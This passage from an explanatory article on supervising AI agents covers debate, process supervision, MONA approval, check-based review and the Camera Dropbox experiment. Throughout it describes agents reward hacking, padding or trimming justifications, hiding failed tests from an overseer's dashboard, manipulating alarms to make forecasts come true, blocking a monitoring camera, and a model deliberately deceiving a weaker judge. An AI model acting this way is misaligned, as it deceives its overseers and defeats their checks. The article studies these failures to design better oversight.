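This moves the burden of finding a mistake from the critic to the prover. The estimator can give the 400 forecasts low probabilities. If the agent doesn't know which forecasts are sound, it can't reliably pick out a wrong probability, so it loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation.

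The prover needs an argument that is stable as well as true, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't greatly change the probability of its conclusion. Suppose the database can handle the load only if 100 independent claims are all true. If each claim has a probability of 99.9%, the conclusion has a probability of about 90%. If each has a probability of 99%, that falls to about 37%. This argument is unstable, and nobody can estimate such probabilities precisely enough to tell the two cases apart. A set of 100 load tests would be much better if most of them would have to be misleading for the conclusion to be false.

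If the prover has only unstable arguments, the method rejects its claim even when the claim is true. This errs on the side of safety, but an overseer would reject some good unfamiliar actions. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier preprint's definition of stability.

The guarantees also assume that the prover can break a true claim into parts that people judge correctly, and that training produces an estimator that responds nearly as well as possible to whatever the prover does. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train such a pair on reading comprehension questions. Their models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative exchanges. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training learns, and argue that larger models alone wouldn't fix it. But their models had only a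 billion parameters and sometimes failed to output a valid probability, so the experiment is weak evidence of how capable models would do.

### What a critique costs

In the DeepMind experiment, the judge voted eight times on each solution with or without a critic. The critic added one response to each attempt, made up of private reasoning and up to 150 words for the judge to read. Most of the extra computation came from the additional training steps needed to reach peak performance. Developers who use the critic only in training need no extra computation once the agent is at work.

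An overseer may also want a critic for risky actions. If the improvement in the three successful pairings carried over and half of all proposals were bad, critiquing 100 proposals would prevent about four or five bad approvals. The critiques would then be worthwhile if preventing one bad approval justified producing more than 20 to 27 of them. That condition is easier to meet for an agent that can take down a shop's database than for one that renames files.

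Further rounds of argument are often unnecessary. In the pairings where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues found that judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they saw the whole debate or only the opening statements. Kenton and colleagues likewise saw no advantage in letting the proposer reply when the judge could reason normally. When they stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited it to 50 words, a reply raised accuracy close to what the normal judge achieved with a single critique.

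One critique is therefore probably enough when the critic is better than the overseer at spotting bad actions and can name something the overseer can check. For example, the engineer can check the claim "the load test ran with the cache on" by opening the report. If the critic can say only that one of 400 forecasts must be wrong, another round of argument is unlikely to help, and the engineer would do better to ask for a new load test.

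## Process supervision: scoring the steps without looking at the outcome

An overseer without a critic can still judge each part of a justification separately. Researchers developed a similar method, called process supervision, for mathematical reasoning. It rewards the individual steps, whereas outcome supervision rewards only the result. According to *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), step scores show where the work went wrong, even when the agent still reaches the right answer.

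### Right answers from wrong reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on grade-school mathematics. Annotators read a language model's solutions next to a reference solution and marked the first major mistake in each. The 1,560 solutions gave 9,856 labelled steps, which the researchers used to train a process reward model. This model predicts whether the steps so far are correct.

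| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a mistake in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the final answer only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then training and selection with the process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two methods got almost the same share of answers right, but the model rewarded only for answers reached far more of its correct answers through faulty reasoning. The last column is noisy, since the 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to agree on a mistake and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

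A reward model trained only on whether final answers were right matched the improvement in the last row without step labels, with 12.7% wrong answers and 3.4% flawed reasoning. Its predictions agreed more closely with the step labels than with the answer labels it was trained on. The researchers caution that this may be specific to their data, since it is hard to reach the right number in these problems through bad reasoning.

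*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used harder problems and much more feedback. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. When the resulting process reward model chose among many solutions to each problem, 78.2% of its choices were right. On 234 problems from recent exams, it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

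The two reward models had been trained on different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison on identical data. Step labels again produced the better reward model, though these labels came from a large model instead of people.

They used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. But an agent trained on step scores can learn to produce steps that the scorer rates highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a model rewarded for plausible-looking steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. For the same reason, *VeriGate* (2026) advises against using process reward models as the main reward.

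### A step in a proof and a claim about the future

Process supervision and the justification scheme both score reasons before anyone sees a result, but they score different kinds of reasons. In process supervision, a solution might go from $5x = 2(3x-7)$ to $5x = 6x - 14$. An annotator who knows algebra can tell whether the second line is right as soon as the model writes it. The steps also produce the answer, so if every step is correct, the answer is too.

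A justification is an argument about what an action will lead to. Three true claims about the cache don't guarantee a successful sale the way correct algebra guarantees $x = 14$.

Process supervision involves a little foresight. Uesato and colleagues told annotators to mark a step as a major mistake if it was incorrect or if it had to be undone to reach the correct solution. The annotators could judge this because they had the reference solution, but an overseer of an unfamiliar action has nothing similar.

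Developers have extended step scoring beyond mathematics. In *FaithMed* (2026), a judge scores each step of a medical model's reasoning against written criteria and compares the step with others based on similar evidence. For agents that act in the world, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it often isn't clear whether a single action was correct, so developers estimate this from eventual outcomes. The resulting scores look like process supervision but still depend on outcomes.

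### Two separate choices

Rohin Shah, the senior researcher on the MONA project, separates two design decisions that are easy to confuse: what to score, such as a step or a result, and whether later rewards count towards earlier steps.

| | Later rewards count towards earlier steps | Each step earns only its own score |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer judges each step | Ordinary agents in the MONA experiments, which learned to hack | MONA |
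| Score comes from results | Ordinary reinforcement learning | The fixed-model variant of the loan task, where hacking returned |

In the MONA experiments, both kinds of agent received the same step scores, so the scores alone didn't prevent hacking. Farquhar and colleagues explain that when ordinary training passes rewards back to earlier steps, step scores encourage an agent to follow a process that looks good and also earns a high final reward. The agent can still learn an undesired strategy that nobody detects.

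This matters for justifications because an agent could use an earlier step to make a later justification look better. Suppose the shop's agent first sets up the dashboard that the engineer will use to check its claims. A full dashboard scores 0.8, and one that leaves out failed tests scores 0.7. The agent then proposes a change, which the engineer would score 0.5 with the full dashboard and 0.8 with the incomplete one. If later rewards count toward the first step, the full dashboard earns $0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3$ and the incomplete one earns $0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5$. If each step earns only its own score, the agent does better with the full dashboard.

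Uesato and colleagues had already done something similar in one version of their training. Their model wrote 96 candidates for each step, kept the one the process reward model scored highest, and continued from there. Later steps did not affect which candidate it kept.

### Scoring a justification claim by claim

To score a justification in parts, the engineer can list its claims and estimate the chance that each one is true, given the ones before it. Lightman and colleagues combined their step scores by multiplying them:

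$$\text{score} = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

Here $q_t$ is the estimated probability that step $t$ is correct, and the product is the probability that all $n$ steps are correct. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes other process reward models that use the lowest or last step score instead.

Suppose the engineer hasn't yet opened the load test report and makes these estimates for the cache proposal:

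| Claim | Estimated chance that it is true |
|---|---|
| Pages stay in the cache for six hours | 0.98 |
| The command that empties the cache failed twice | 0.98 |
| Last week's test reached twice today's expected traffic | 0.95 |
| That test ran with the cache off | 0.60 |
| If so, switching the cache off is better than the alternatives | 0.80 |

The product is 0.44 and the lowest score is 0.60, so under either rule the engineer checks the test report. The average is 0.86, which hides the low score. An agent rewarded for the average could also raise it to 0.95 by adding ten obviously true statements, such as that the sale starts at noon.

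Training has produced this kind of padding. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes rewarding a small model for each sentence that was faithful to its source. The model began writing correct sentences that added nothing, so the researchers reduced the reward for sentences that closely resembled earlier ones.

Multiplying has the opposite fault. Every claim with a probability below 1 lowers the score, so the agent gains by saying less. If it leaves out the last two claims in the table, the product rises from 0.44 to 0.91, and the lowest score and the average rise too. None of these rules works if the agent decides which claims to include. The engineer needs to list what would have to be true for the action to be good, and give a low score to any item the agent hasn't addressed.

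Even a complete list can mislead a reader who only checks whether each claim sounds plausible. Ten claims that each have a 90% chance of being true, given the earlier ones, have only about a 35% chance of all being true. A reader who objects to none of them may be much more confident in the whole list than that.

A flaw can also be in how two claims combine, even if each seems reasonable alone. Suppose an agent proposes switching off a database's cache. It might write that the database passed last week's test at twice today's traffic, and then that a database that has handled twice the traffic can handle today's. But the test ran with the cache on, so it doesn't show that the database can handle today's traffic without it.

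A judge who sees one claim at a time will miss this. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Numbering the steps doesn't solve the problem either. The model that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic still learned to fool its judge when it had to write in numbered steps.

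### Making checks count instead of prose

Zhang and colleagues propose a review in which the model's text gets no credit by itself. The reviewer fixes the claim and the source records in advance, then runs checks and stops if one fails. The model's explanations can help the reviewer decide where to look, but only a passed check counts as evidence.

Let $q$ be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and $c$ the lowest chance that the reviewer does the check correctly. In the worst case, every botched check passes, so a false claim passes with probability at most

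$$\bar{q} = 1 - c(1-q)$$

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by $1/\bar{q}$. To accept at most 5% of false claims, the reviewer waits until the evidence reaches $1/0.05 = 20$. For Freivalds' check, which randomly tests whether two tables of numbers were multiplied correctly, $q$ is a half. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, each pass doubles the evidence, and five passes are enough because $2^5 = 32$.

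Many practical checks are much weaker. In the conference schedule example, each of the organiser's random checks has a 99% chance of missing a single conflict among 100 requirements. With $c = 0.9$, the organiser needs more than 300 passes, which is far more than anyone would do by hand. It is better to check all 100 requirements once, preferably with a program.

A reviewer can follow a hunch and keep the guarantee. Zhang and colleagues show how to mix questions prompted by the conversation with random ones, as long as the reviewer sets the share of random questions before each round. If half are random, the guarantee is calculated as if the others catch nothing, so each pass counts for about half as much. The engineer could use this to investigate a suspicious claim while still sampling settings that the agent never mentioned.

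A conversation gives weaker protection without prescribed checks. In simulations where Claude Sonnet 4.6 deliberately defended wrong answers to difficult science questions, a smaller Claude model accepted 12 of 198. When the researchers told Sonnet that its opponent was a smaller model and told it to keep up a convincing defence, the smaller model accepted 18, though the increase could be due to chance. On harder questions, with no instruction to deceive, the smaller model accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged, but only 25% of the right ones.

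*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) limits the agent's prose further by replacing most of it with a form. The agent states the purpose of its action, the tool, the resources affected, the expected effect, the risk and any untrusted material involved. A server compares these entries with records that the agent can't edit. It blocks the action if an entry contradicts the records, and refers it to a person if information is missing or uncertain. A form that matches the records doesn't give the agent any new permissions.

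Suppose a user asks for an export of at most 500 customer records. The agent is allowed to declare a limit of 200 and export 150, because the command stays within the declared limit, which stays within the request. If the agent declares 2,000 and exports 2,000, its explanation matches its command, and only the record of the user's request shows that both exceed what the user asked for.

The researchers tested the design on invented cases, 96 of which contained a contradiction that should block the action.

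| What the server requires | Contradictory actions allowed |
|---|---|
| Any explanation that isn't blank | 62.5% |
| A correctly completed form | 57.3% |
| A form that matches the command | 36.5% |
| A form that also matches the server's records | 0% |

The zero shows only that the software follows its own rules, because Zhu and Wang used the same rules to decide which actions it should block. The first row isn't evidence about persuasion either, since nobody read the explanations. Real models also had trouble with the form. In a trial of four, the server reached the intended decision in 70 of 96 first attempts, and in 65 of 96 after the models received feedback and tried again.

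A form like this could have exposed the false justification for switching off the cache. If it had a field for whether the load test ran with the cache off, the server could have compared the entry with the test's log. That comparison wouldn't have shown whether slow pages are better than wrong prices. Records can show what happened and what the user permitted, but the overseer still has to decide whether the action is worthwhile.

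What the judge is asked matters a great deal for that decision, because an explanation can give a true reason and still be useless. In one case from *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, a model told a family applying for public housing that its assets were too high. That was true, but the family also owned a home, so the agency would have refused it even if its assets had been lower.

Asking a judge whether acting on the explanation would succeed helps only if the judge can answer accurately. The weakest of the three judges rated a useful explanation above a useless one only 67% of the time, compared with about 97% for the best. Asking the explaining model for every rule that caused the refusal also helped, raising the share of useful explanations by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that started below 90%.

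The engineer could use both ideas. The agent would list everything that must be true for its action to succeed, and the engineer would ask whether the action would succeed if all of that were true.

### Whether the score may use what happened afterwards

All these methods require the overseer to predict how an action will turn out. The overseer could avoid this by waiting and scoring the result instead. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways of constructing approval, listed roughly from safest to least safe.

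| Source of the approval | What a justification can do |
|---|---|
| 1. The overseer predicts whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task | Show how the overseer could build on the action |
| 2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | Explain the benefit, including what the agent plans to do next |
| 3. A stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, makes the forecast | Inform the predictor, or mislead it |
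| 4. The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and scores the result | Steer how the overseer finishes it |
| 5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer scores the result | Add little, because the simulated result sets the score |
| 6. The agent finishes the task in reality, and the overseer scores the result | Add little, because this is ordinary reinforcement learning |

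The justification scheme fits best in the second row. The first row is safer but excludes any action that only the agent could follow up. If the engineer doesn't know how to run a shop without a cache, switching the cache off would score badly even if the agent could manage the rest. The researchers expect the second row will often be the right choice, and they used it in their main experiments.

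A stronger predictor lets the overseer approve more actions, but the predictor may understand something the overseer doesn't. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal about nationality and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the price was high. If the audit were good enough, it might help to ask the traders whether an auditor would find the decision fair instead of whether it would earn a high reward.

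In the fourth row, the overseer would never knowingly complete a reward hack, but the agent can benefit from nudging the overseer into completing one by accident. A justification is an obvious way to do that. For example, if the agent persuades the engineer to silence the database's alarms "to avoid distraction during the sale," the result will show fewer alarms.

The fifth row's one advantage over the sixth is that the agent gains nothing by exploiting real-world features that the simulator lacks. Otherwise, a very good simulator recreates the incentives of ordinary training.

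Farquhar and colleagues leave testing the order of this list to future work, but the list does show why many process reward models don't count as approval. Some developers label a step automatically by how often solutions that continue from it reach the right answer. Those labels depend on outcomes, so they belong near the bottom of the list even though each applies to a single step.

### A forecast that the agent can make come true

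Outcomes could also enter in a way that seems safer. The agent could include a forecast in its justification, such as a 60% chance that the sale will run without a database alarm, and receive a penalty later if the forecast was poor. A standard penalty is the squared error. If the agent forecasts probability $p$ and the real chance is $t$, the expected penalty is

$$t(1-p)^2 + (1-t)p^2 = (p-t)^2 + t(1-t)$$

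Only the first term on the right depends on the forecast, and it is zero when $p = t$. If the real chance is 0.6, an honest forecast has an expected penalty of

$$0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$$

Exaggerating the forecast to 0.9 raises the penalty to 0.33. An agent that can't affect the result therefore does best by reporting the probability it actually believes. Weather forecasters are roughly in this position.

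The shop's agent can affect the outcome it forecasts, because it runs the servers. It can raise the threshold for the database alarm so high that the alarm never sounds, forecast success with certainty, and receive no penalty. It could do equally well by forecasting an alarm and then setting one off. The penalty gives the agent a reason to forecast honestly, but also a reason to make the result predictable, whether or not the result is good.

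This can cause trouble even if the agent doesn't tamper with anything. The remaining term, $t(1-t)$, is largest when the result is most uncertain. If the forecast penalty counts towards the reward for proposing an action, the agent gains by avoiding uncertain actions, and unfamiliar actions are often uncertain.

It is safer to use past results to check the overseer's judgement than to reward the agent. The engineer can look back at last year's approvals, find that optimistic load estimates were usually wrong, and treat the next one more sceptically, without changing the reward for any earlier action. But if the engineer keeps updating the scoring rule from the agent's measured results, actions that improve the measurements will gradually earn more approval, including actions that merely keep an alarm from sounding. The engineer therefore needs to investigate some of those results independently,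 for example by reading the database's own logs.

### Blocking the camera

Farquhar and colleagues used their Camera Dropbox game to study measurement tampering and how good approval has to be. A small grid contains an agent, two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into the hole and loses 0.01 points for every move. A camera monitors the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the agent should score only once. But if the agent first blocks the camera's view with one box, it can get both boxes into the hole and score twice.

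The researchers varied the optimisation horizon, which is the number of steps whose rewards the agent takes into account. Approval came from a policy that played the game as intended, so moves that brought the agent closer to delivering one box earned more approval. With a horizon of one step, as in MONA, the agent delivered one box. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera more often.

The researchers then added random errors to the approval. The agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task, but even with large errors, some horizons let it succeed without hacking. This is encouraging for overseers whose judgement is merely inaccurate. But the agent in this game couldn't write, so it couldn't influence the errors. An agent that writes the justification the overseer reads can influence the overseer's mistakes, so they won't be random.

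In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the exact approval with a learned version. One simple classifier estimated the chance that the agent was behaving as intended, another estimated the chance that it was hacking, and the first estimate minus the second served as approval.

| Source of the reward | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Game score, ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
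| Exact approval, MONA | 0% | 99.9% |
| Learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original researchers released. In the third row, the agent didn't hack but usually failed at the task. Heath trained it for at most a few thousand steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each setting once. Heath acknowledges that an agent that can barely push a box has little opportunity to block a camera, so longer training could lead to either success or hacking. The hacking classifier also had to learn what hacking looks like, so someone must already know about the hack.

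### How large a step can be

A justification covers one step, so the size of the step determines how much the overseer has to check. Farquhar and colleagues say a step should be safely smaller than the smallest one in which the agent could do unacceptable damage. That limit may allow long steps for a weak agent, but they expect it may be severe for a strongly superhuman one, and they don't know how severe.

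Time also limits what the engineer can approve. If each claim takes five minutes to check and the sale starts in an hour, the engineer can check at most twelve. An action that depends on forty claims is too large to approve that morning, even if it is a good one.

Dividing a check into parts helps only if the parts are much easier than the whole. Zhang and colleagues compare multiplying two tables of numbers directly with running five random checks that take the same total effort. If a person multiplies correctly about 94% of the time, a wrong product could get through about 6% of the time, compared with about 3% for the five checks. These reliabilities are assumptions, and when the researchers halve the assumed mental load of direct multiplication, it does about as well as the five checks.

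Steps can also be too small. If the agent has to justify every click, the engineer learns why it opened a menu but not what it is trying to achieve. Shah suggests that for an agent using a computer, one step might contain around a hundred clicks. The agent could then justify a complete change to a setting, which an engineer can evaluate.

Designers can adjust the optimisation horizon as well as the step. An agent could consider the rewards of the next few steps and rely on approval for everything after that. A longer horizon usually makes the agent more capable and gives it more room for multi-step hacks, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues construct a decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because an attractive second step leads to a loss on the third.

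A smaller step might be to switch the cache off for one product page for five minutes. To justify that, the agent only has to show that the page gets little traffic and that the engineer can quickly undo the change. The engineer approves the trial before seeing its result. The agent can then use the measured load to help justify the next step, and the engineer can read that load directly from the database. The engineer also has to keep count of the pages that have lost the cache, so that the trials don't add up to a full switch-off.

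Some actions can't be tried on a small scale first. Deleting the only copy of last year's orders can't be undone after a five-minute trial, and deleting them one at a time only slows the loss. The engineer then has to check everything the justification depends on, make a copy first, or refuse.
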